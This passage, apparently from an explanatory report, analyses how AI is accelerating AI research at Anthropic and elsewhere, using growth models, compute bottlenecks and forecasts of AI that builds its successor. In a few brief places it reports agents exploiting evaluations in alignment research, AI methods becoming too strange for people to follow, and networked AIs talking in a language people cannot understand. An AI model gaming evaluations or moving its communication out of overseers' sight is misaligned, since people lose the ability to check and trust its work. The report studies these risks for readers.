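METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably helped when progress first sped up in late 2025. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, draw the same figure from METR's estimates.

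Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of progress in training methods, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also redacted. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are uncertain how to interpret it too. The evidence that benchmark scores are rising faster is therefore stronger than the evidence for why.

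Anthropic also cancelled part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

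The assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's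 early-warning threshold, which depends on whether the pace of research has doubled.

### Fast researchers, slower progress

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, and its staff now informally report that internal models make them about 12 times faster. Yet the models improve only about twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra shows how these figures could all be true. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

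Better models come from more training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra suggests 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' work, but also compute for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't provide. If work and compute matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the necessary speed-up today at around 10 times.

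These assumptions are rough, and the result may match the staff's own estimates by coincidence. Still, the calculation shows how AI can transform a researcher's day while changing the whole company's pace much less. Economic models are needed to work out what this implies for further growth.

### Why human review becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic describes the same effect inside its engineering teams with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

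1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If AI does 80% of a job 10 times faster, for instance, the job as a whole speeds up by a factor of 3.6. Even if AI finished that 80% instantly, the factor could not exceed 5, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before.

People still review code. Suppose an engineer spent an hour a day in 2024 checking colleagues' code. If everyone now merges eight times as many lines and the engineer reads at the same speed, checking them with the same care takes eight hours a day. The real increase is probably smaller, since line counts exaggerate it, but Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. The company can accept the delay, have people read less of each change, or let AI read it for them.

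At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now examines each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters the codebase. The company reviewed past failures of claude.ai, its public service, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. All of those bugs had got past the existing checks, so Claude can catch some bugs that those checks miss. The test left out bugs that people had caught, so it doesn't show that Claude could replace people. Because the code's author and reviewer are now both Claude models, they may also overlook the same mistakes.

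Research results are harder to review than code because there may be no test to run. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. They note that a company could run thousands of such agents in parallel. At $22 an hour, more agents are cheap, but a person still has to work out whether each promising result is a discovery or another exploit of the evaluation. Anthropic's researchers can still work out what the agents did, but the company says the methods may become too strange for people to follow, an outcome it calls "alien science".

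As the other steps get faster, each day of review delays more progress. If models improve at twice the earlier rate, a one-month review delays as much progress as a two-month review would have before. A company that waits may also lose its lead to one that doesn't. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that stopping alone would mostly change who leads.

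Leaders at both companies have called for a slowdown. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. A few days earlier, OpenAI had published an account of how AI was speeding up its research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time that this acceleration was creating new dangers, and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

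## Economic models: when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

When AI does the research that improves AI, progress won't necessarily keep speeding up. Each advance makes the AI better at research, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Economists use growth models to work out which effect is stronger. The answer also depends on how much compute is available for experiments, since AI can't replace every experiment with reasoning.

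### The growth condition

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how efficiently developers turn training compute into capability. If a new method lets them train an equally good model with half the compute, *A* has doubled. The model's central equation is

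growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *R* is research effort. The exponent λ sets how strongly progress responds to more effort, and β sets how much harder new ideas become as software improves. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of *A* halves the growth that the same effort produces.

With a fixed research team, growth therefore slows down. Companies have kept it going by hiring people and buying chips. Now suppose AI does the research, and *R* rises in proportion to *A* because better software gets more research out of the same chips. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

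growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, *A* keeps doubling at a steady pace, and if λ is smaller, growth fades even though no human is slowing the loop down.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, this factor is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87.

But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research effort is the square root of their product. When compute is fixed and only AI labour grows with *A*, the exponent 1.2 falls to 0.6. Each doubling then takes 2^0.4, or about 1.3, times as long as the last. The difference soon becomes very large, as these figures show for a first doubling that takes one year:

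| | Time for ten doublings | Time for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1.2 | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| Exponent 1.0 | 10 years | 1 year |
| Exponent 0.6 | 47 years | 16 years |

Taken literally, the first row leads to infinitely good software after 7.7 years, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. A real loop would hit some limit before then. The exponents can also change, so a loop may accelerate for a while and then fade.

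### How strong the loop is now

Research effort doesn't automatically rise in proportion to *A*, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much it does rise. They follow an improvement around the loop. Better software makes a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the effort yields more software. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the following terms is greater than 1:

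(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to software)

The paper estimates the return to research, λ/β, by comparing growth rates. Software efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR adapted for Anthropic. In Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and the paper assumes that doubling software efficiency does the same. In the units of the equation, the last term is 6.5.

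Research effort therefore has to rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff now work four times as fast, as they estimated in March 2026, the gain per point is

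4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9%. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, because a loop below that threshold still magnifies the growth from outside inputs. The figures above give a loop strength of about 0.56. If that stayed constant, software would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback (1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3).

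The 9% may be too high, because staff probably overestimate their speed-up and their labour is only part of research effort. If labour counts for half of that effort, a fourfold gain in labour is a twofold gain in effort, or about 4% per point. The 9% may also be too low for recent points, because an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19%. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's results that the gain per point must have been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues also think it has.

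The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate cited in the paper puts growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of training is counted. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so the 9% would be enough. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also judges that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. It concludes that AI that could fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better systems within months, even with a fixed stock of chips.

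In an informal note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider several ways an acceleration could fade but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra's inference that twice the progress takes roughly ten times the research labour works backwards, from the measured pace to the labour behind it. It rests on three assumptions:

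1. **Training compute keeps growing at its old rate.** Capability depends on software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add up. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, software now has to contribute three to double the total from two units to four.
2. **Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and AI adds only labour.** This is why Cotra squares the gain in software progress to get the gain in labour.
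3. **The human workforce grows no faster than before.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra's figure of 10 times allows for several months of this.

Cotra likens the gain to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days of work out of every calendar day. Hiring is the wrong comparison because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

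The growth equation gives a rough check on how fast the necessary labour rises. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and software that was tripling every year starts to grow 2.5 times as fast. This takes about 6 times the labour at first, about 14 times after three months (near Cotra's figure), and about 170 times after a year. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, so either most of the acceleration is recent or something besides labour has contributed.

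Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that compute contributed because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays on its old path, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour. If compute rises by the same factor as labour, 2.5 times the labour is enough. Tadepalli calculates that this would put AI's share of the acceleration below half, whereas METR's guess was about 80%. He argues from Anthropic's incentives, while METR relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow the self-improvement loop more than METR's figures suggest.

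### Scarce compute and slow experiments

The calculations so far use a Cobb-Douglas formula, which assumes that extra labour always helps, though less and less. METR (2026) uses the same type of formula to combine coding with other work in its analysis of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. If coding takes half the time and AI multiplies only coding output by eight, total output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8. Applied to labour and compute, the formula implies that 100 times the labour gives 10 times the progress with no new chips.

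That may be too optimistic. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, the limit on progress is closer to Amdahl's law. When each accounts for half the work, even unlimited labour can only double the pace. The fixed-compute loop in the table would then fade even sooner.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labor and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. A major difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If methods that work on small models usually work on large ones, researchers can run many tests with little compute. Otherwise, each useful test needs more compute every year.

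Most AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on how much abundant cognitive labour could speed up AI progress, and one said that experiments were already queuing for compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so agents increasingly compete for compute with the experiments they design.

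By contrast, METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, though its analysis of the question is redacted. Compute is also growing. The world's stock of AI chips increases about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model and find that it can push the total past the threshold even when the software loop alone falls short. The economic loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

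More agent time doesn't necessarily help either. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. Similarly, in a METR experiment published in July 2026, an agent's progress on speeding up the training of a small language model levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Its first improvements came more cheaply than those of human contributors, who cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. This result comes from a single run, and a better model can also find harder improvements, so a plateau for one generation of agents doesn't set a limit for the next.

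### Weak judgement and the word "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the loop has what it needs to work. He asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is, since the agents are many copies with the same training rather than one system that improves as a whole, and each loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal for one task. A model can get better at whatever the signal measures without getting better at choosing the next signal. Because nothing new comes in from outside, he expects the copies to converge on the same ideas, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left.

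He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The agents had to design and run a study without seeing the paper, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could set up the experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had clearly failed.

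The growth equation requires only that research effort rise as software improves. It doesn't require a "self", and the evaluator can come from anywhere. But the objection does apply to λ, because doubling the number of agents adds little if the second batch proposes the same experiments as the first. The agents in Anthropic's alignment experiment converged in this way when people gave them no separate starting directions. This made their search less productive, but they still far outscored the human researchers.

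Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks that weak judgement matters less in AI research than in other fields. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he notes that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, while showing little sign that it can ask deep new questions. This is a serious gap for mathematicians, who want understanding, but AI companies mostly want methods that work, and an agent can find many of those by persistently combining known ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier from ideas already known at the time.

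Patel's argument explains why agents could contribute a great deal despite results like those in the NeurIPS experiment. It doesn't show that they could work without people, because someone still has to notice that an approach has failed. But the agents' judgement may be improving. By Anthropic's own count, which Patel quotes, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

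Even a loop that accelerates may improve only some abilities. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar possibility from their equations. If training has two parts that cost the same and AI can improve only one, the total cost can fall by half but no further. They call such an episode a "growth spurt", and think one is very likely because agents are better at some parts of model training than others. Gains within a single part can also be limited; code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, can get at most twice as fast.

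### What a network of small contributors changes

The agents on a network such as Hyperspace tune small models that they don't run on, so better software (*A*) doesn't increase research effort (*R*). The network's research speeds up when more people join or when a company releases a better model for the agents to use. The equation predicts that without such outside help, progress slows as the easy ideas run out.

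A network could restore the link by running its agents on a model it trained itself, but that model would be far weaker than a frontier one. Working at small scale also makes it harder to find better methods. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that better methods multiplied the efficiency of small training runs by about 1.5 each year and that of frontier runs by 2.5. At those rates, efficiency doubles every 21 months for small runs and every 9 months for frontier runs.

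Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability *C* depends on software *A* and training compute *T* as follows:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better methods help here only up to the level that the available compute can support. A frontier company might have 1,000 times as much compute as a network, which is about the gap between Grok 4 and Covenant-72B. If both used the same methods, and these worked equally well at every scale, the company's lead in capability would be 1,000-fold. In the extreme case, the lead could be a million-fold, because the network would gain nothing from methods that work only in large runs. Further software improvements would then not help the network until it had more compute.

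The bias towards large runs may exist partly because companies expected to have more compute each year and so had little reason to look for methods that suit small budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers, or an AI working on fixed compute, might find such methods by looking for them. Autoresearch is a search of this kind, since it rewards whatever trains best in five minutes on one chip.

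Volunteers also bring compute, so the fixed-compute case only partly applies to a growing network. A thousand laptops can run a thousand small experiments at once, though they can't run one large experiment quickly. Research effort grows more slowly than the number of experiments if the nodes all copy the same leader or pursue a result that was only luck. An AI company can spend its revenue on chips, but a network has to persuade the owners of its machines to stay, which on Bittensor depends on what the tokens are worth.

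## Forecasts of AI that builds its successor alone

The growth equations describe the conditions under which a self-improvement loop would speed up, but not the date. Forecasters' dates range from 2027 to about 2050. They disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they are also predicting different events. A company might have an AI that can train its own successor years before any AI can do every office job, and in either case people might still approve each new model.

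### Clark's 60% by the end of 2028

The most detailed public argument for a particular date comes from Jack Clark, in *Import AI 455*, an essay of May 2026. Clark gives a probability of at least 60% that AI research and development with no human involved will happen by the end of 2028. He puts the chance by the end of 2027 at 30%, and does not expect it in 2026. Taking 60% as his figure, if 2027 passes without the event, the chance that it happens in 2028 is

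(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 43%

Clark describes the event in slightly different ways. At the start of the essay it is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and at the end it is a frontier model that can train a successor by itself. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he imagined telling an AI "Make a better version of yourself" and leaving it to do the rest. All three versions describe what an AI can do, so a company could have such a system and still require human review before adopting the result. Clark also doesn't specify how much better the successor must be, so the event could happen without the runaway growth that Good described.

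He expects a proof of concept with a weaker model first, within a year or two of the essay. Doing the same with frontier models would be more difficult because they cost far more and many people work extremely hard on them.

Clark co-founded Anthropic and heads the Anthropic Institute, the company's arm for studying the effects of AI. *Forbes* put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026, according to 字母榜's Chinese-language profile *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). He therefore gains if investors believe that AI will soon be very powerful. Anthropic has also built its brand on warning about risk, and Axios called the launch of the institute's research agenda partly "a positioning play". But Clark argues mainly from public data, which readers can check.

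### The benchmarks behind the date

Clark's case starts with tests of the skills that AI developers use. On three of them, scores rose steeply within about two and a half years, and two of the three are now close to the maximum:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix reported problems in real software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
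| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Rerun a paper's code and answer questions about the results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Build systems for 75 past machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

Clark also relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. For the best models, it rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026, a 1,440-fold increase. Clark points out that much of an AI researcher's day consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, so these now fall within the time horizon.

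A 50% success rate is far below what an agent would need to work alone, however. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and failures go uncorrected, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. METR also measures the horizon at 80% success, which was only 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

PostTrainBench comes closest to the event Clark forecasts. An agent gets a small model with publicly available weights and has to train it to do better on a given benchmark. In April 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions trained by the models' own developers. Clark finds about half their score impressive because those developers are among the best in the field. But the models had at most 4 billion weights, and the agent did only the last stage of training, after somebody else had built the model and chosen the benchmark.

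Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. That helps with flaws particular to one test, but in every test a person has already decided what the task is and how to score it, and the trend can't correct for this shared weakness. Clark concedes this only for writing code that runs efficiently on particular chips, where AI does unusually well because a program can easily check the results.

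Benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models reach the top of the scale. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

### From engineering to research

Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering and perhaps all of it. He is less sure about research, which also involves deciding what to try. But he argues, as Anthropic does, that AI development needs few original ideas, because most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. An AI with little creativity could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

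He thinks some creativity is still needed, so he gives only a 30% chance for 2027. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will take this as a sign of a fundamental deficiency in current methods that human invention would have to fix.

In May, there was little evidence of AI creativity. Mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. But in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

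These results weaken Clark's main reason for expecting 2028 rather than 2027, but they don't remove it, because Clark had warned that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to AI. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, but nobody has a similar check for whether a research direction is worth a year of work and millions of dollars of compute. Anthropic says that choosing goals is the part of the job Claude does worst. In an October lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, printed in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) announced that the singularity had begun, but he made the more modest claim about self-improvement that AI "is contributing to its own development".

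A commenter on Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, summarises one estimate of how long the step from engineering to research might take. Once AI can do all the engineering, people working without AI's help might need about five more years to build an AI that can do all the research. AI's help would shorten this to two and a half years if it doubled the pace of progress, or to one year if it made progress five times as fast. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much automated engineers speed up everything else, including experiments that have to wait for compute.

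### What "AI 2027" predicted

The commenter was summarising the argument of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, a company's AI automates all coding and then advances to superintelligence within 2027.

The year in the title, 2027, was the group's mode, the single most likely year, and the authors' medians were later. Many readers took it as the group's central estimate. When a forecast has a long tail, one year can be likelier than any other even if most of the probability lies after it. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and the others' were later still. He suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

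In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, they said, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The start of 2027 was 21 months after the scenario's publication, and at 65% those 21 months become about 32 (21 / 0.65), which leads to December 2027.

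The individual measures differed widely from the average, though. The speed-up of AI research, the measure closest to self-improvement, was the furthest behind. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that it was at only 17% of the predicted level by the group's own estimate. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. A member of the group replied that the revenue of AI companies had since overtaken the prediction.

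### How the group's model works

Around the end of 2025, the group replaced the scenario with a formal model that gave later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported forecasts of the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

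The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder. An AI counts as one if the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better software) an Automated Coder requires and when a company will have that much.

The group first based the estimate on METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe two serious problems with this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and this assumption can change the forecast date a lot.

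By August 2026 they preferred a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from this factor, because a factor of 1 means AI gives no help, and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the remainder doubles every six months, the factor rises to 2, 3, 5 and then 9 over two years. This measure avoids the problem of the time horizon but requires an accurate figure for today's speed-up, and most available figures come from engineers' own estimates.

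The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update moved the forecasts only slightly earlier.

### The November 2026 update

Then METR published its estimates for Anthropic, which imply that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put reality five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given a pace that high in November a probability of under 4%.

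The update concentrates on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. Now all the authors think it will likely arrive in 2027. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
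|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

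The last method uses a model that simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions. The group kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In half of these, the SAR arrived by February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because the acceleration in those futures builds up more slowly.

The February date therefore comes from a small, extreme part of a model that had just made a badly wrong prediction, and its authors could not draw strong conclusions about why. The simpler methods don't have that problem, but they are less independent than they look because nearly all of them use figures from one company, either through METR or through Anthropic's own staff. METR also said it would not be surprised if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that extra 0.3,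 its contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, and most of the reason for moving the dates would disappear.

All the dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. That assumption could fail, since leaders at both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slowdown. If "likely" means a 60% chance without a slowdown, and there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that pushes the milestone past 2027, the overall chance of reaching it by the end of 2027 is 45%.

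The group is also campaigning for a slowdown. In a July 2026 essay, it recommended an agreement between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the November update, it calls for an industry-wide pause. Forecasts of early dates make that campaign more urgent, which is a reason to treat them with caution. However, the group published later dates when the evidence pointed that way, which somewhat hurt its reputation.

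Even the SAR milestone does not require AI to improve without human intervention. It is based on a comparison of how useful two research teams are, so a company could pass it and still have people approve every new model.

### A broader event and a company target

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as an AI on the market that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as a person doing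 the same work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Because the years assume that AGI does arrive, the overall chances are lower:

0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, and 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050

(Multiplying medians like this is only approximate.)

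These dates are compatible with Clark's, because an AI could train its successor without being able to do the work of a lawyer or an accountant, and the panel's event also requires a product at a reasonable price. But they conflict with another forecast from the AI Futures Project, which gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That event is about as broad as the panel's, and the small differences in definition can't explain a gap of more than ten years.

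The panel's forecast has already proved too slow on one question. It expected the 80% time horizon to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. METR (2025) ran a more relevant pilot survey with the institute on how far AI would speed up AI research, but only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters took part.

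OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had an "internal goal" of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might miss this goal. The goal has no probability attached, and it helps OpenAI attract money and staff whether or not the company meets it. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", but a system that fits either description could still have a human supervisor.

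Anthropic has officially predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's assessment, put the chance of this at around 6%. Anthropic gives only "20XX?" as the date when AI will build and train its own successors.

The forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecaster | Event | Date and probability | Method | Interest |
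|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its successor alone | 30% by end of 2027, at least 60% by end of 2028 | Judgement from public benchmarks | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best human team without AI | "Likely" in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Trends and simulation | Campaign for a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends and simulation | Campaign for a slowdown |
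| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 | Survey | Panel includes industry leaders |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028, no probability | Company plan | Is building it |

### Forecasts about networks

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, has described something closer to a network than the single AI, or single company's AI, in these other forecasts. In a Harvard talk that Nikola quotes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schmidt said he expected AGI in the next few years. "Some number of years after that", computers would start talking to each other, probably in a language people can't understand, and their collective intelligence would rise very rapidly. Schmidt said of these computers, "We're going to unplug them all."

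That gives an order of events but no date for the network and no probability. Schmidt has been more specific about self-improvement in general. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* reports that in December 2025 he expected AI to be learning on its own within four years, by about the end of 2029. He presented this partly as a common belief in the industry, which he calls the "San Francisco Consensus". He sits on the board of SandboxAQ, an AI company, and has devoted much of his career to the technology.

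Schmidt's plan to unplug the computers would work if they were in a few companies' data centres. On a decentralised network, thousands of owners would have to unplug them. But the computers he describes may well belong to a handful of companies, and so not form a decentralised network. The same may be true of Karpathy's swarms of agents, which he expects every frontier lab to use.

The closest thing to a dated forecast for decentralised networks is Epoch AI's extrapolation that their training runs could catch up with frontier runs around 2031. It covers only compute, and Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last. Clark's expectation of an early proof of concept may matter more, because he expects an AI to build its successor first with small models. A decentralised network could train a model of that kind, though not a frontier model. Clark gives no probability for this happening on such a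 network and does not discuss who would own the computers.

### How earlier forecasts have done

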